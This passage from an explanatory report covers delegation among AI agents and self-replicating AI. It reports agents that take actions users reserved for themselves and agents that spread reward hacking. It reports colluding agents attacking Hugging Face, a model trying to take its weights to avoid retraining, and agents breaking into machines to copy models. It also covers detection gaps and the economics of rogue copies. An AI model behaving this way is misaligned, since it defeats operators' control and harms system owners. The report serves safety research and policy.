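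| 4% | 10% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a small blind spot soon becomes the limit. If it covers 4% of faults, three reviewers do almost as well as ten.

Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems checking other AI systems share many blind spots. They build a large penalty for this into their model but don't measure how much the blind spots overlap. Kohli (2026) measures this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine AI models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

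All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel was wrong about once in eleven cases.

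These figures don't transfer directly to code review. The models are older, the task is different, and the test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. People also make correlated errors, though Kohli found less correlation among human annotators. But the nine judges came from different model families, and copies of one model probably share even more errors.

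A copy can still be a useful reviewer. If the permits subagent takes down the wrong fee from the council's website, a second copy that starts afresh from the same page will probably notice. But if the council changed a rule last month and both copies rely on what they learned in training, neither will notice the mistake. A reviewer with different evidence, such as a person who phones the council, would help the baker more than five more copies reading the same text.

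### What gets lost along the chain

Reviewing the final result is harder when the instruction has changed as it was passed down. Suppose each handover preserves what the operator wanted 98% of the time. Five handovers then preserve it about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and twenty preserve it 67% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes a 3% loss at each step and calculates a loss of about 14% after five agents and 26% after ten. Economists call this the agency cost of hierarchy, because messages passed through layers of managers get distorted in the same way.

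The calculation assumes that every handover is equally risky and that nobody further down corrects a mistake. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in practice by giving agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions. For example, an agent had to prepare a batch of payments but not issue any until the user approved, even though the tools to issue them were available. In some tests a single agent did everything. In others, supervisor agents divided the job, and only the agents at the bottom used the tools. The table averages the results for five models.

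| Levels of supervisors | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (single agent) | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| One | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Delegation made the agents better at completing tasks but also much more likely to take unauthorised actions. Adding a third level of delegation barely improved the completion rate, but it raised the share of tasks with an unauthorised action by eight percentage points.

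More than 70% of the cases in which a user's restriction was lost or weakened occurred at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the job. Longer chains mainly added agents that could act on the altered instruction. An operator checking for lost or weakened restrictions should therefore start with the lead agent's first set of instructions.

But lost messages explain only part of the problem. With three levels of supervisors, agents running Qwen3.7 Plus took an unauthorised action in 33.5% of tasks, but the restriction had been lost or weakened in only 1.3%. In most cases, the agent that broke the restriction had apparently received it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 50.5% of tasks but took an unauthorised action in only 1.0%, because the agents at the bottom held back anyway. An AI judge decided whether a restriction had survived. In a comparison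 with human labels, it missed about a sixth of the losses, which is far too few to explain the gap between Qwen's two rates.

Mixed teams took unauthorised actions most often. When GPT-5.6 Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the supervised teams did so in 24.9% of tasks on average. All-Sol teams averaged 1.0%, and all-Nano teams averaged 9.4%. Operators have a financial reason to pair an expensive lead with cheap workers, and testing each model by itself would not reveal the risk.

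The tasks were artificial, but Xu and colleagues describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed that the agent had full access to the user's files, which the user had not authorised in the request.

### How a condition turns into a remark

Agents pass on some parts of an instruction more reliably than others. *EAIR* (2026) followed messages through simulated companies staffed by agents, using ten models. The agent left out the manager's doubts in 137 of the 146 first summaries that the researchers assessed, but the scope of the job changed in no more than 3.3% of cases at any handover. In one run, agents gradually came to state as fact that an approval had been given, when nobody had given it. One agent emailed this claim to the customer, even though it had earlier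 noticed that the approval was missing.

Later steps caught some of these errors. Of 150 runs, 96 contained such a change, and in 60 of those the change did not get past the company's own agents. The simple calculation, which assumes a fixed loss at every step, leaves out these corrections, so it can overestimate the loss in a chain whose members check one another.

A condition can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with cases in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that a necessary approval was missing. A second agent then wrote a handover note, and a third acted on it. In one example, the second agent mentioned the missing security approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document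 anyway.

When the note passed on the warning unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. When the note left the decision to somebody else, the warning lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the next agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of the warnings but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases, so a person who checked only for forbidden actions would have missed most of the weakened warnings.

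When the researchers then put the full warning back into damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop had the same effect, while restoring only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. These results show that an agent needs to know what it must not do, as well as what is wrong. The percentages don't measure how often such failures happen at work, because Sun and colleagues chose the kinds of note they expected to cause trouble and told the acting agent that a caveat alone was no obstacle.

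### Work split too small to judge

Dividing a job can hide a problem even if every instruction arrives intact. Suppose the baker asks her agent to prepare a new cake for sale. One subagent finds a cheaper flour, which may contain traces of nuts. Another writes the label from the recipe, and a third sets the price. Each does its part correctly, but the label has no nut warning. A person who checked each subagent's work separately would approve all three. To see the mistake, somebody has to compare the flour's specification with the label.

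The lead agent should be that reader, but it sees only summaries. If the first subagent reports only the name and price of the flour, the lead agent has no reason to ask about nuts. A human manager who approves the final cake from a one-page report has the same problem.

A dishonest operator can use this effect deliberately. In JURIST's example of the three strangers, only whoever combined their answers could see that the errands amounted to surveillance. Smaller errands reveal less about the whole job. The same is true for subagents if each sees only its own part, so a model that would refuse the whole job may well carry out every piece of it.

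Splitting work can also protect people. A hospital may not want the person who books its taxis to read patients' medical records. Workers therefore can't have access to everything, and somebody higher up has to be able to look at the parts together.

### Can a hired worker stop a bad job?

Hired people may act as a safeguard because they can refuse a job or report it. However, a worker who receives one small errand has much less information for making that decision than the people who refused to cheat in the die-roll experiment, who had read the whole instruction.

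Such a worker can still report what is happening on the spot. If the photographer finds the market pitch flooded, the baker will hear of it only if the posting leaves room for a comment and the agent passes it on.

Regular employees are better able to spot bad instructions. Felix Carson can judge which of Luna's requests to skip because he sees their consequences in the shop every day. Someone hired for twenty minutes lacks that experience and is more likely to carry out an instruction that only an insider would recognise as foolish.

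Workers' refusals do little to stop a suspicious task when many people apply for it. Suppose 29 people apply, the early median on RentAHuman, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing once the details become clear. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the client has about a 95% chance of finding someone willing.

Having more applicants makes refusal less effective but reporting more effective, because one report may be enough. If each of the 29 has a 5% chance of reporting the task, the chance that at least one does is about 77%. Both calculations assume that the applicants can recognise the problem, which splitting the job prevents. A report also achieves nothing unless someone with the power to stop the task reads it.

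No one yet knows how often workers on these marketplaces refuse or report jobs. The evidence is better on what happens when an AI agent warns its teammates.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can also spread reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

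In the first experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna (unrelated to the shop manager), 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that told team members how the software accepted work. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

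Agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, so later experiments controlled what each agent saw. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of those experiments.

| Model | No accepted cheats shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

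Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Putting agents in a team therefore does not always lead to copying, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though a reviewer caught nearly all of it. The reviewer, also an AI, read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. There are two likely reasons. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. The code also shows a method that works, even when it is labelled "rejected".

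Warnings from an honest agent helped if they came before the software accepted the bad work and appeared where other agents would notice them. When an honest agent posted a message in the team's chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the software had already accepted it. In a different experiment with unlabelled work, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A similar note in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

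Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The experiments are also limited because most used a single model and a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with a test that honest work could not pass. Agents running a market stall or working in an accounts department may face fewer or different temptations to cheat.

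A serious case outside such experiments came to light in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Redwood Research's web edition of the same investigation (2026) adds that more than 90% of the agents active on their shared message board during the attack joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The investigators had over a thousand very long records, and had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

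## Could an AI system copy itself and keep running without its operators?

An operator can stop a subagent because it runs on machines that the operator or the provider controls. If an agent installed working copies of a model on other people's machines, the operator might not be able to stop them. In 2026, three groups of researchers got agents to install such copies on computers prepared for the purpose. Outside such tests, Anthropic has seen no fully rogue self-replicating program, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's research.

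### What it would need

- Weights: an agent can download an open-weight model's file, but it would have to steal a closed model's.
- Machines: the model needs enough memory and computing power to run. A mid-sized open-weight model fits on one data-centre chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.
- Money or stolen computing power: somebody pays for the chip and the electricity, whether the system itself or the owner of a machine it has broken into.
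- Persistence: the copy has to survive restarts, software updates, unpaid bills and an owner who wonders why the machine is slow.
- Human help, for some tasks: a cloud company may ask a new customer for proof of identity, and a broken machine needs someone to repair it.

An AI system might be able to replicate without copying its weights in two ways. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores one, in which a model writes the code and training material that a computer uses to build the model's successor. The models in its proof-of-concept tests have about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (roughly, weights), thousands of times fewer than the models in the tests below. A large model would need money and chips to train its successor, and training costs far more than copying a file.

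An agent can also copy itself without copying the model's weights. *personality self-replicators*, a forum discussion from March 2026, is about agents that copy only their instructions and memory and keep using a provider's model. Copying this way takes very few resources, but the provider can stop every copy by closing the accounts.

### The early tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, METR, which ran the TaskRabbit test, published a broader study of "autonomous replication and adaptation". This includes an agent's ability to cope with new obstacles as well as copy itself. Four simple agents tried 12 tasks related to this ability and completed only the easiest.

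In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the parts of the process separately, using 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 groups. Models could start copies on rented cloud computers and take weights from lightly protected machines, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet, but might soon if they improved in these areas or had human help.

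An agent that succeeds at separate parts of a job may still fail at the whole job. If a job has five steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it gets through all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Allowing ten tries at each step hides this problem, because the agent may not get that many in a real attempt.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. In one 2025 result, an agent running the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts. It had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in or pay. In other tests, agents copied themselves before a shutdown and told each copy to make another. The researchers set up both situations, including the software that warned the agents of the shutdown.

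### Palisade's test of May 2026

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the break-in and the copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a named machine on an isolated network and set up a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table excludes refusals from the success rate and shows them separately.

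| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |

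The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it copied a different model onto a new machine. Opus had no access to its own weights, so the researchers supplied those of Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that copy then had to continue alone, its chance of success would be closer to 19% than to 81%, and perhaps lower. When the researchers started Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier copies had set up, it succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third.

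Qwen3.5-122B had the most trouble with delegation. It gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs and was then supposed to start a subagent to do the copying. The subagent started in only 15 runs, and nine of these ended with a working copy.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It received one instruction at the start, and each copy set up the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. We can't tell from this one demonstration how often such a chain would succeed.

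Scores rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 that November and 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All of these models are now several releases old, so the best current ones would probably score higher on the same test.

### Spreading through a network

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading when owners repair the weaknesses it relies on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto that used an open-weight model to decide how to attack each machine. The researchers withheld the details that would help others build one.

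The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. Patching one weakness may therefore not be enough to stop such a worm.

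Of the 20 infected machines, only those with a suitable chip could run the model, and the others sent queries to them. Clearing every machine with a suitable chip would have left the rest without a model to use.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no cause for panic.

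In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They were concerned that small models might spread through smart ovens, television boxes and other household devices that nobody monitors. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

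The longest test used eight simulated Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese account of the study. The smaller models could do individual steps but failed to complete the sequence.

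As in Palisade's test, the agent installed a different model. GLM-5.2 put the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. The other small models failed, which suggests that a Llama copy could not have carried on without GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, a small model that can do the whole sequence in a simplified test may fail outside it.

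When copies of a 9-billion-parameter model left notes for their successors, later copies got better at setting up a model on new hardware without being retrained. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Giving the model a much stronger one to consult didn't help, because it couldn't produce useful questions.

### How much did the researchers make easy?

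Critics mainly object that the researchers removed most of what would stop such a system. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly comparing the test environment to "soft jelly". Palisade's targets each had one planted weakness and no other defences, and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and say that the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

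Size is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that moving a large model around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, and that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. An AI start-up might therefore miss 119 gigabytes arriving on a server, though a hospital that has never run a language model should notice.

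The Anthropic test drew sharper criticism. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the target machines required no login, that the researchers' own software launched the agents, and that the agents were told to spread. Nolan reports his view that the researchers had set the test up to succeed and it still "failed to demonstrate the headline".

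Kurtzer is right that no small model completed the sequence the warning describes. His point about open access is weaker for this kind of device. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, reached more than two million, mostly cheap Android boxes and routers, so criminals clearly find many that are easy to enter. But eight identical simulated devices don't represent two million real ones well, because real devices differ in age, software and internet connection, and their owners switch them off at night.

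The devices are also very slow. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, which cost $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the baker's permits subagent would need more than 14 hours just to write its 20,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that two million such boxes could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would only match that of about 40 top data-centre chips, which anyone could rent for a total of $100 to $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give. Someone who only wants computing power would do better to rent the chips, but the boxes matter because no single company could switch them all off.

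### Ability is not inclination

In all three of the 2026 tests, people told the agents to spread, so the results measure what agents can do when instructed, not whether they would try it unasked. Air and colleagues make this distinction and say that their test addresses only ability.

A criminal can tell a model to copy itself in one sentence, so a system can be dangerous without any inclination of its own to do so. The model may refuse, but in Palisade's test refusal rates varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none of the 114 runs against the second, and 78% of runs against the third. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

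Evidence that agents try to copy themselves without being told to is thinner. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Agents have made attempts in experiments designed to provoke them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. A 2025 study put models under pressure to keep a service running and gave them control of a group of machines, and more than half tried to copy themselves.

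An agent can resort to self-spreading software because something is obstructing its task. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents had to convert the same system into different programming languages. None had been told about the others. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to attack one another, though the malware did not contain copies of the models.

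An agent can also cause harm outside a test because it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real systems during exercises they had been told were simulated. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, recognised that they were outside their task.

A rogue deployment can stay inside the company where it starts. In May 2026 METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, though probably not one that would survive a serious effort to remove it.

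There is a theoretical reason to expect future agents to be more inclined to copy themselves. An agent with a long task is more likely to finish it if nobody shuts it down, and a spare copy could continue the task after a shutdown. Developers are training agents for increasingly long tasks, which could unintentionally reward this behaviour. But developers can also reward agents for stopping when told to, and the Institute's tests found no such attempts while agents' ability was rising quickly. Those tests end in 2025, however, and today's agents work for much longer without supervision.

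### From one copy to a million

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a small replicator would take days to double. After *t* days, one copy has become

2^(*t*/3).

If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million after 20 doublings, or 60 days. If it doubled every hour, which is roughly how long Palisade's agents needed to make a copy once they had a target, it would take 20 hours. The rate depends mostly on how long it takes to find the next machine, which none of these tests measured on the open internet.

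This calculation assumes that nobody removes copies. A population that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day. If defenders remove a share *r* of the copies each day, the population changes by a factor of 1.26 × (1 − *r*) per day.

| Share removed each day | Change in the number of copies | Time to a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 3 days | 60 days |
| 10% | Doubles every 5.5 days | 110 days |
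| 15% | Doubles every 10 days | 202 days |
| 20% | Doubles every 88 days | 4.8 years |
| 25% | Halves every 12 days | Never |

Defenders have to keep removing more than about 20.6% of the copies each day to outpace new ones, but they don't have to find them all at once. If they deleted 99% of a million copies in one day and then stopped, the remaining 10,000 would grow back to a million in about 20 days.

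Epidemiologists describe the same threshold with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below one. For a replicator, it is the average number of working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. In the 94 runs against a third target where Qwen3.5-122B didn't refuse, it succeeded 6 times. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to make one working copy, and each attempt is another chance for someone to notice. If refusals count as failures, it would need about 70 attempts.

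Chance also matters while there are few copies. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of removal before it can spread, and otherwise makes two new copies and then stops. The reproduction number is 1.2, so a large population would grow. The probability *p* that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out satisfies

*p* = 0.4 + 0.6 × *p*²,

which gives two thirds. Ten copies starting separately would all die out only 1.7% of the time. Early detection is therefore worth much more than the same effort later, and someone who deliberately releases many copies is more dangerous than one escaped agent.

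Copying can be detected because it leaves signs, such as large data transfers and machines that are suddenly busy. A home's internet provider could notice a television box sending out several gigabytes, since such boxes normally receive data. But Air and colleagues found that their agents set up each copy differently, so a rule that detects one copy may miss another.

Growth also stops when suitable machines run out. The Toronto worm reached about 20 of the 33 machines available to it. If only 100,000 machines in the world were both vulnerable and powerful enough, there could never be more than 100,000 copies, whatever the doubling time. Stronger default passwords would lower that limit, and the UK has banned weak ones on household devices.

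Rival replicators would compete for the same machines. One participant in the forum discussion expects cheap replicators to almost immediately fill any niche that can support them. Ordinary malware already competes this way. Mirai, which hijacked household devices in 2016, removed other malicious programs from the machines it entered. Competition would slow each replicator, but could favour those hardest to find or remove.

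### Copies that pay their way

A replicator could also rent its machines, but it would then need customers of its own to pay for them. Suppose each copy earns *y* a day and its computing costs *c* a day. If *y* is less than *c*, the copy will run out of money. If *y* is greater than *c*, it can save the amount *F* needed to start another copy.

Suppose the chip costs $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and *F* is one day's rent in advance, also $36. A copy that earns $48 a day saves $12 a day and can start a new copy after three days. If every copy does the same, the number of copies doubles every three days, as in the earlier calculation. A copy that earns $40 a day saves only $4 a day and needs nine days.

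Removal makes this harder. If a copy has a chance *r* of removal each day, it lasts 1/*r* days on average and saves (*y* − *c*)/*r* in that time. It can pay for at least one successor on average only if this is more than *F*, which means that

*y* > *c* + *r* × *F*.

| Cost of starting a copy | Chance of removal each day | Income needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| $36 | None | More than $36 |
| $36 | 10% | More than $39.60 |
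| $36 | 50% | More than $54 |
| $500 | 10% | More than $86 |
| $500 | 50% | More than $286 |

Removing a copy sets the system back most when copies are expensive to start. A cloud company that requires a large deposit, or proof of identity that the system has to buy, raises the start-up cost *F*, so the system loses more money with every later removal.

Honest work would probably not pay a rogue copy enough for long. The competition that lowers wages for work that copies can do also lowers what a rogue copy can charge. Suppose a day of computing costs $36, and businesses running the same model legally sell a day of its work for $37.80, a 5% profit. A rogue copy that charges the same saves $1.80 a day and needs 20 days to save the $36 to start another. If each copy has a 10% chance of being removed each day, it must earn $39.60 a day to replace the copies that are lost, so at $37.80 the rogue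 copies eventually die out. A rogue copy also has no company name, no customer reviews and nobody to sign a contract. Growth makes the problem worse, because a million copies that each earned $48 a day would have to find $48 million of work every day.

Fraud and extortion may pay better, since the copy doesn't have to compete on price, but they give victims and the police a reason to look for it, so *r* rises along with *y*.

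Guan and colleagues point out that when an AI system copies itself onto stolen machines, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the owner of the machine pays for the chip and the electricity. *c* and *F* are then both zero, so the income condition no longer applies and a copy can spread without earning anything. Its spread is limited instead by the supply of vulnerable machines and the speed of removal. A replicator that steals computing power is therefore more likely to reach large numbers than one that must earn money to pay for it, and defenders can do more to limit it by securing machines than by watching payments.

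Thieves can't expect much income from cheap devices. Fifteen television boxes that together run at 0.39 tokens a second produce about 34,000 tokens a day. Even if customers paid $40 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.2's output, the boxes would bring in only $1.35 a day. Output from a model small enough to run on them would sell for far less.

### Would it help to pay people?

An AI system could hire people to help with tasks it can't do reliably itself. The models in *RepliBench* had trouble with identity checks, but a person can open an account in a real name, collect a parcel or plug in a machine. The median offer for account fraud in RentAHuman's early postings was $13. With a 10% daily chance of removal, adding that fee to *F* raises the income a copy needs by only $1.30 a day.

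Exposure is a larger problem for the system, because every hire adds a witness, a payment record and usually a photograph or a message. If each hire has a 2% chance of leading an investigator to the system, the chance that at least one of 50 hires does so is 64%. Even a worker who doesn't understand the plan may expose the system by telling the police about a stranger who paid for a cloud account.

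Hiring also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If every copy needed one person, a million copies would need more people than the 787,000 profiles that RentAHuman claims, and half of those people would have to start work in the last three days. The system could avoid this by putting a thousand copies on one account, but the cloud company could then stop all thousand by closing that account. Copies on stolen television boxes could rarely afford to hire anyone, because a $25 errand would use up more than 18 days of income from a group of 15 boxes, even at the generous price above.

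Paying people would therefore help most at the beginning, when a few copies need accounts and machines, and would become a liability as the number of copies grew. One willing accomplice would be more useful than fifty strangers, because someone who wants the system to run could pass the identity checks, pay the first bills and restart copies that fail. This fits Watkins's view that criminals who use agents are a more immediate worry than agents acting alone on the internet. An accomplice would also give investigators a person to look for, with a bank account and an address.

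## What measures could keep hiring and copying within limits?

Investigators can look for a human accomplice, and most proposed limits on hiring and copying also depend on an identifiable person or company. A marketplace can reject a job posting, a model provider can end a session, and a cloud company can close an account. These limits work best when a known operator uses a closed model and worst when an anonymous operator runs an open-weight one.

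### Telling workers who is hiring

A worker needs to know whether an agent posted the job and who is responsible for it. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that marketplaces label clients accurately and show whether each posting came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman already records the channel, so showing it would take almost no extra work. The channel would be only a clue to whether the client is an agent, because a job that an agent posts through a web browser looks like one posted by a person.

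Finding out who is responsible for the agent is harder. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", in which somebody verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to the agent. The marketplace could keep the name private and release it only for a good reason, such as an unpaid worker's legal claim. The photographer would know that the job came from a verified client without learning the baker's address.

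A database of names can leak, and some people, such as whistle-blowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Identities are also for sale, so a dishonest operator could cheaply hire someone to pass the identity check in the operator's place.

Badges can mislead too. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman's "certified" badge on several abusive postings. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. Neither paper tests whether better labels would change which jobs workers accept.

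The EU's AI Act already requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious. Under this rule, the photographer could learn that the client is software, but not whose software it is.

### Caps, approvals and screening

An operator, a marketplace or a payment company can cap what an agent spends. Tomašev and colleagues suggest low caps and compulsory supervision for agents with little track record, and more freedom for those with a good one. They warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

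A spending cap has to cover everything the operator spends, because an agent with a $100 limit per posting can post more often. Even a strict total cap does not prevent harmful jobs that cost little. At the median offer, hiring three strangers to watch somebody's movements would cost $75.

Human approval can stop a job before anyone does it. Mehta and Deshkumar would require it for certain types of job, and whenever the price or the number of places passes a set threshold. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each posting, approval costs $1, or 4% of a $25 job.

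Human reviewers find it hard to stay attentive when most of the requests they read are harmless, even if software filters them first. Suppose agents make 10,000 hiring requests, of which 100 are harmful. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 333 hours. If software flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the others, the reviewer has 585 to read, which takes 19.5 hours. Only 90 of those, or about 15%, are harmful, so the right answer is still usually "approve". The software also misses ten harmful requests, which the reviewer never sees.

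Tomašev and colleagues say that interrupting reviewers too often is likely to cause alarm fatigue. They propose letting routine work proceed without interruption and requiring reviewers to give reasons for their decisions when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against adding a person who has no real control just to take the blame.

Automatic screening costs little, and simple rules caught many of the crude early postings on RentAHuman. But a marketplace that checks each posting separately will miss an operator hiring three strangers for errands about the same person. Grouping postings by operator might reveal the connection, but not if the operator posts each errand on a different marketplace.

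Mehta and Deshkumar also propose an escrow lock, which would stop a client from closing a job after people have applied unless the client pays or formally rejects them. The lock would make it harder for clients to take work without paying, although they could still reject good work.

### Somewhere to report a suspicious job

A "report" button is easy to add, but Chan and colleagues also include in a reporting system a way to filter out worthless reports and a way to analyse and act on the rest. A marketplace would therefore need staff who can freeze an account before the task is finished.

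Workers also need a reason to use the button, since reporting a $25 job usually means losing $25. When a report proves correct, the marketplace could pay the worker for their time from the client's escrow. Chan and colleagues point to aviation, where confidential reporting makes people more willing to share mistakes.

The main drawback of a reporting system is false reports. A rival could use an agent to write hundreds of convincing complaints. Accepting reports only from verified people would reduce false reports, but it might deter workers who fear the client from coming forward.

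Reports from people who receive odd requests are particularly useful against agents that users run on their own computers. No provider monitors these agents, so a recipient may be the first person outside the operation to see any sign of it.

### How many copies, and how deep?

An operator or provider can limit how many subagents each agent starts and how many layers of subagents there can be. The table shows the largest team these limits allow, including the lead agent.

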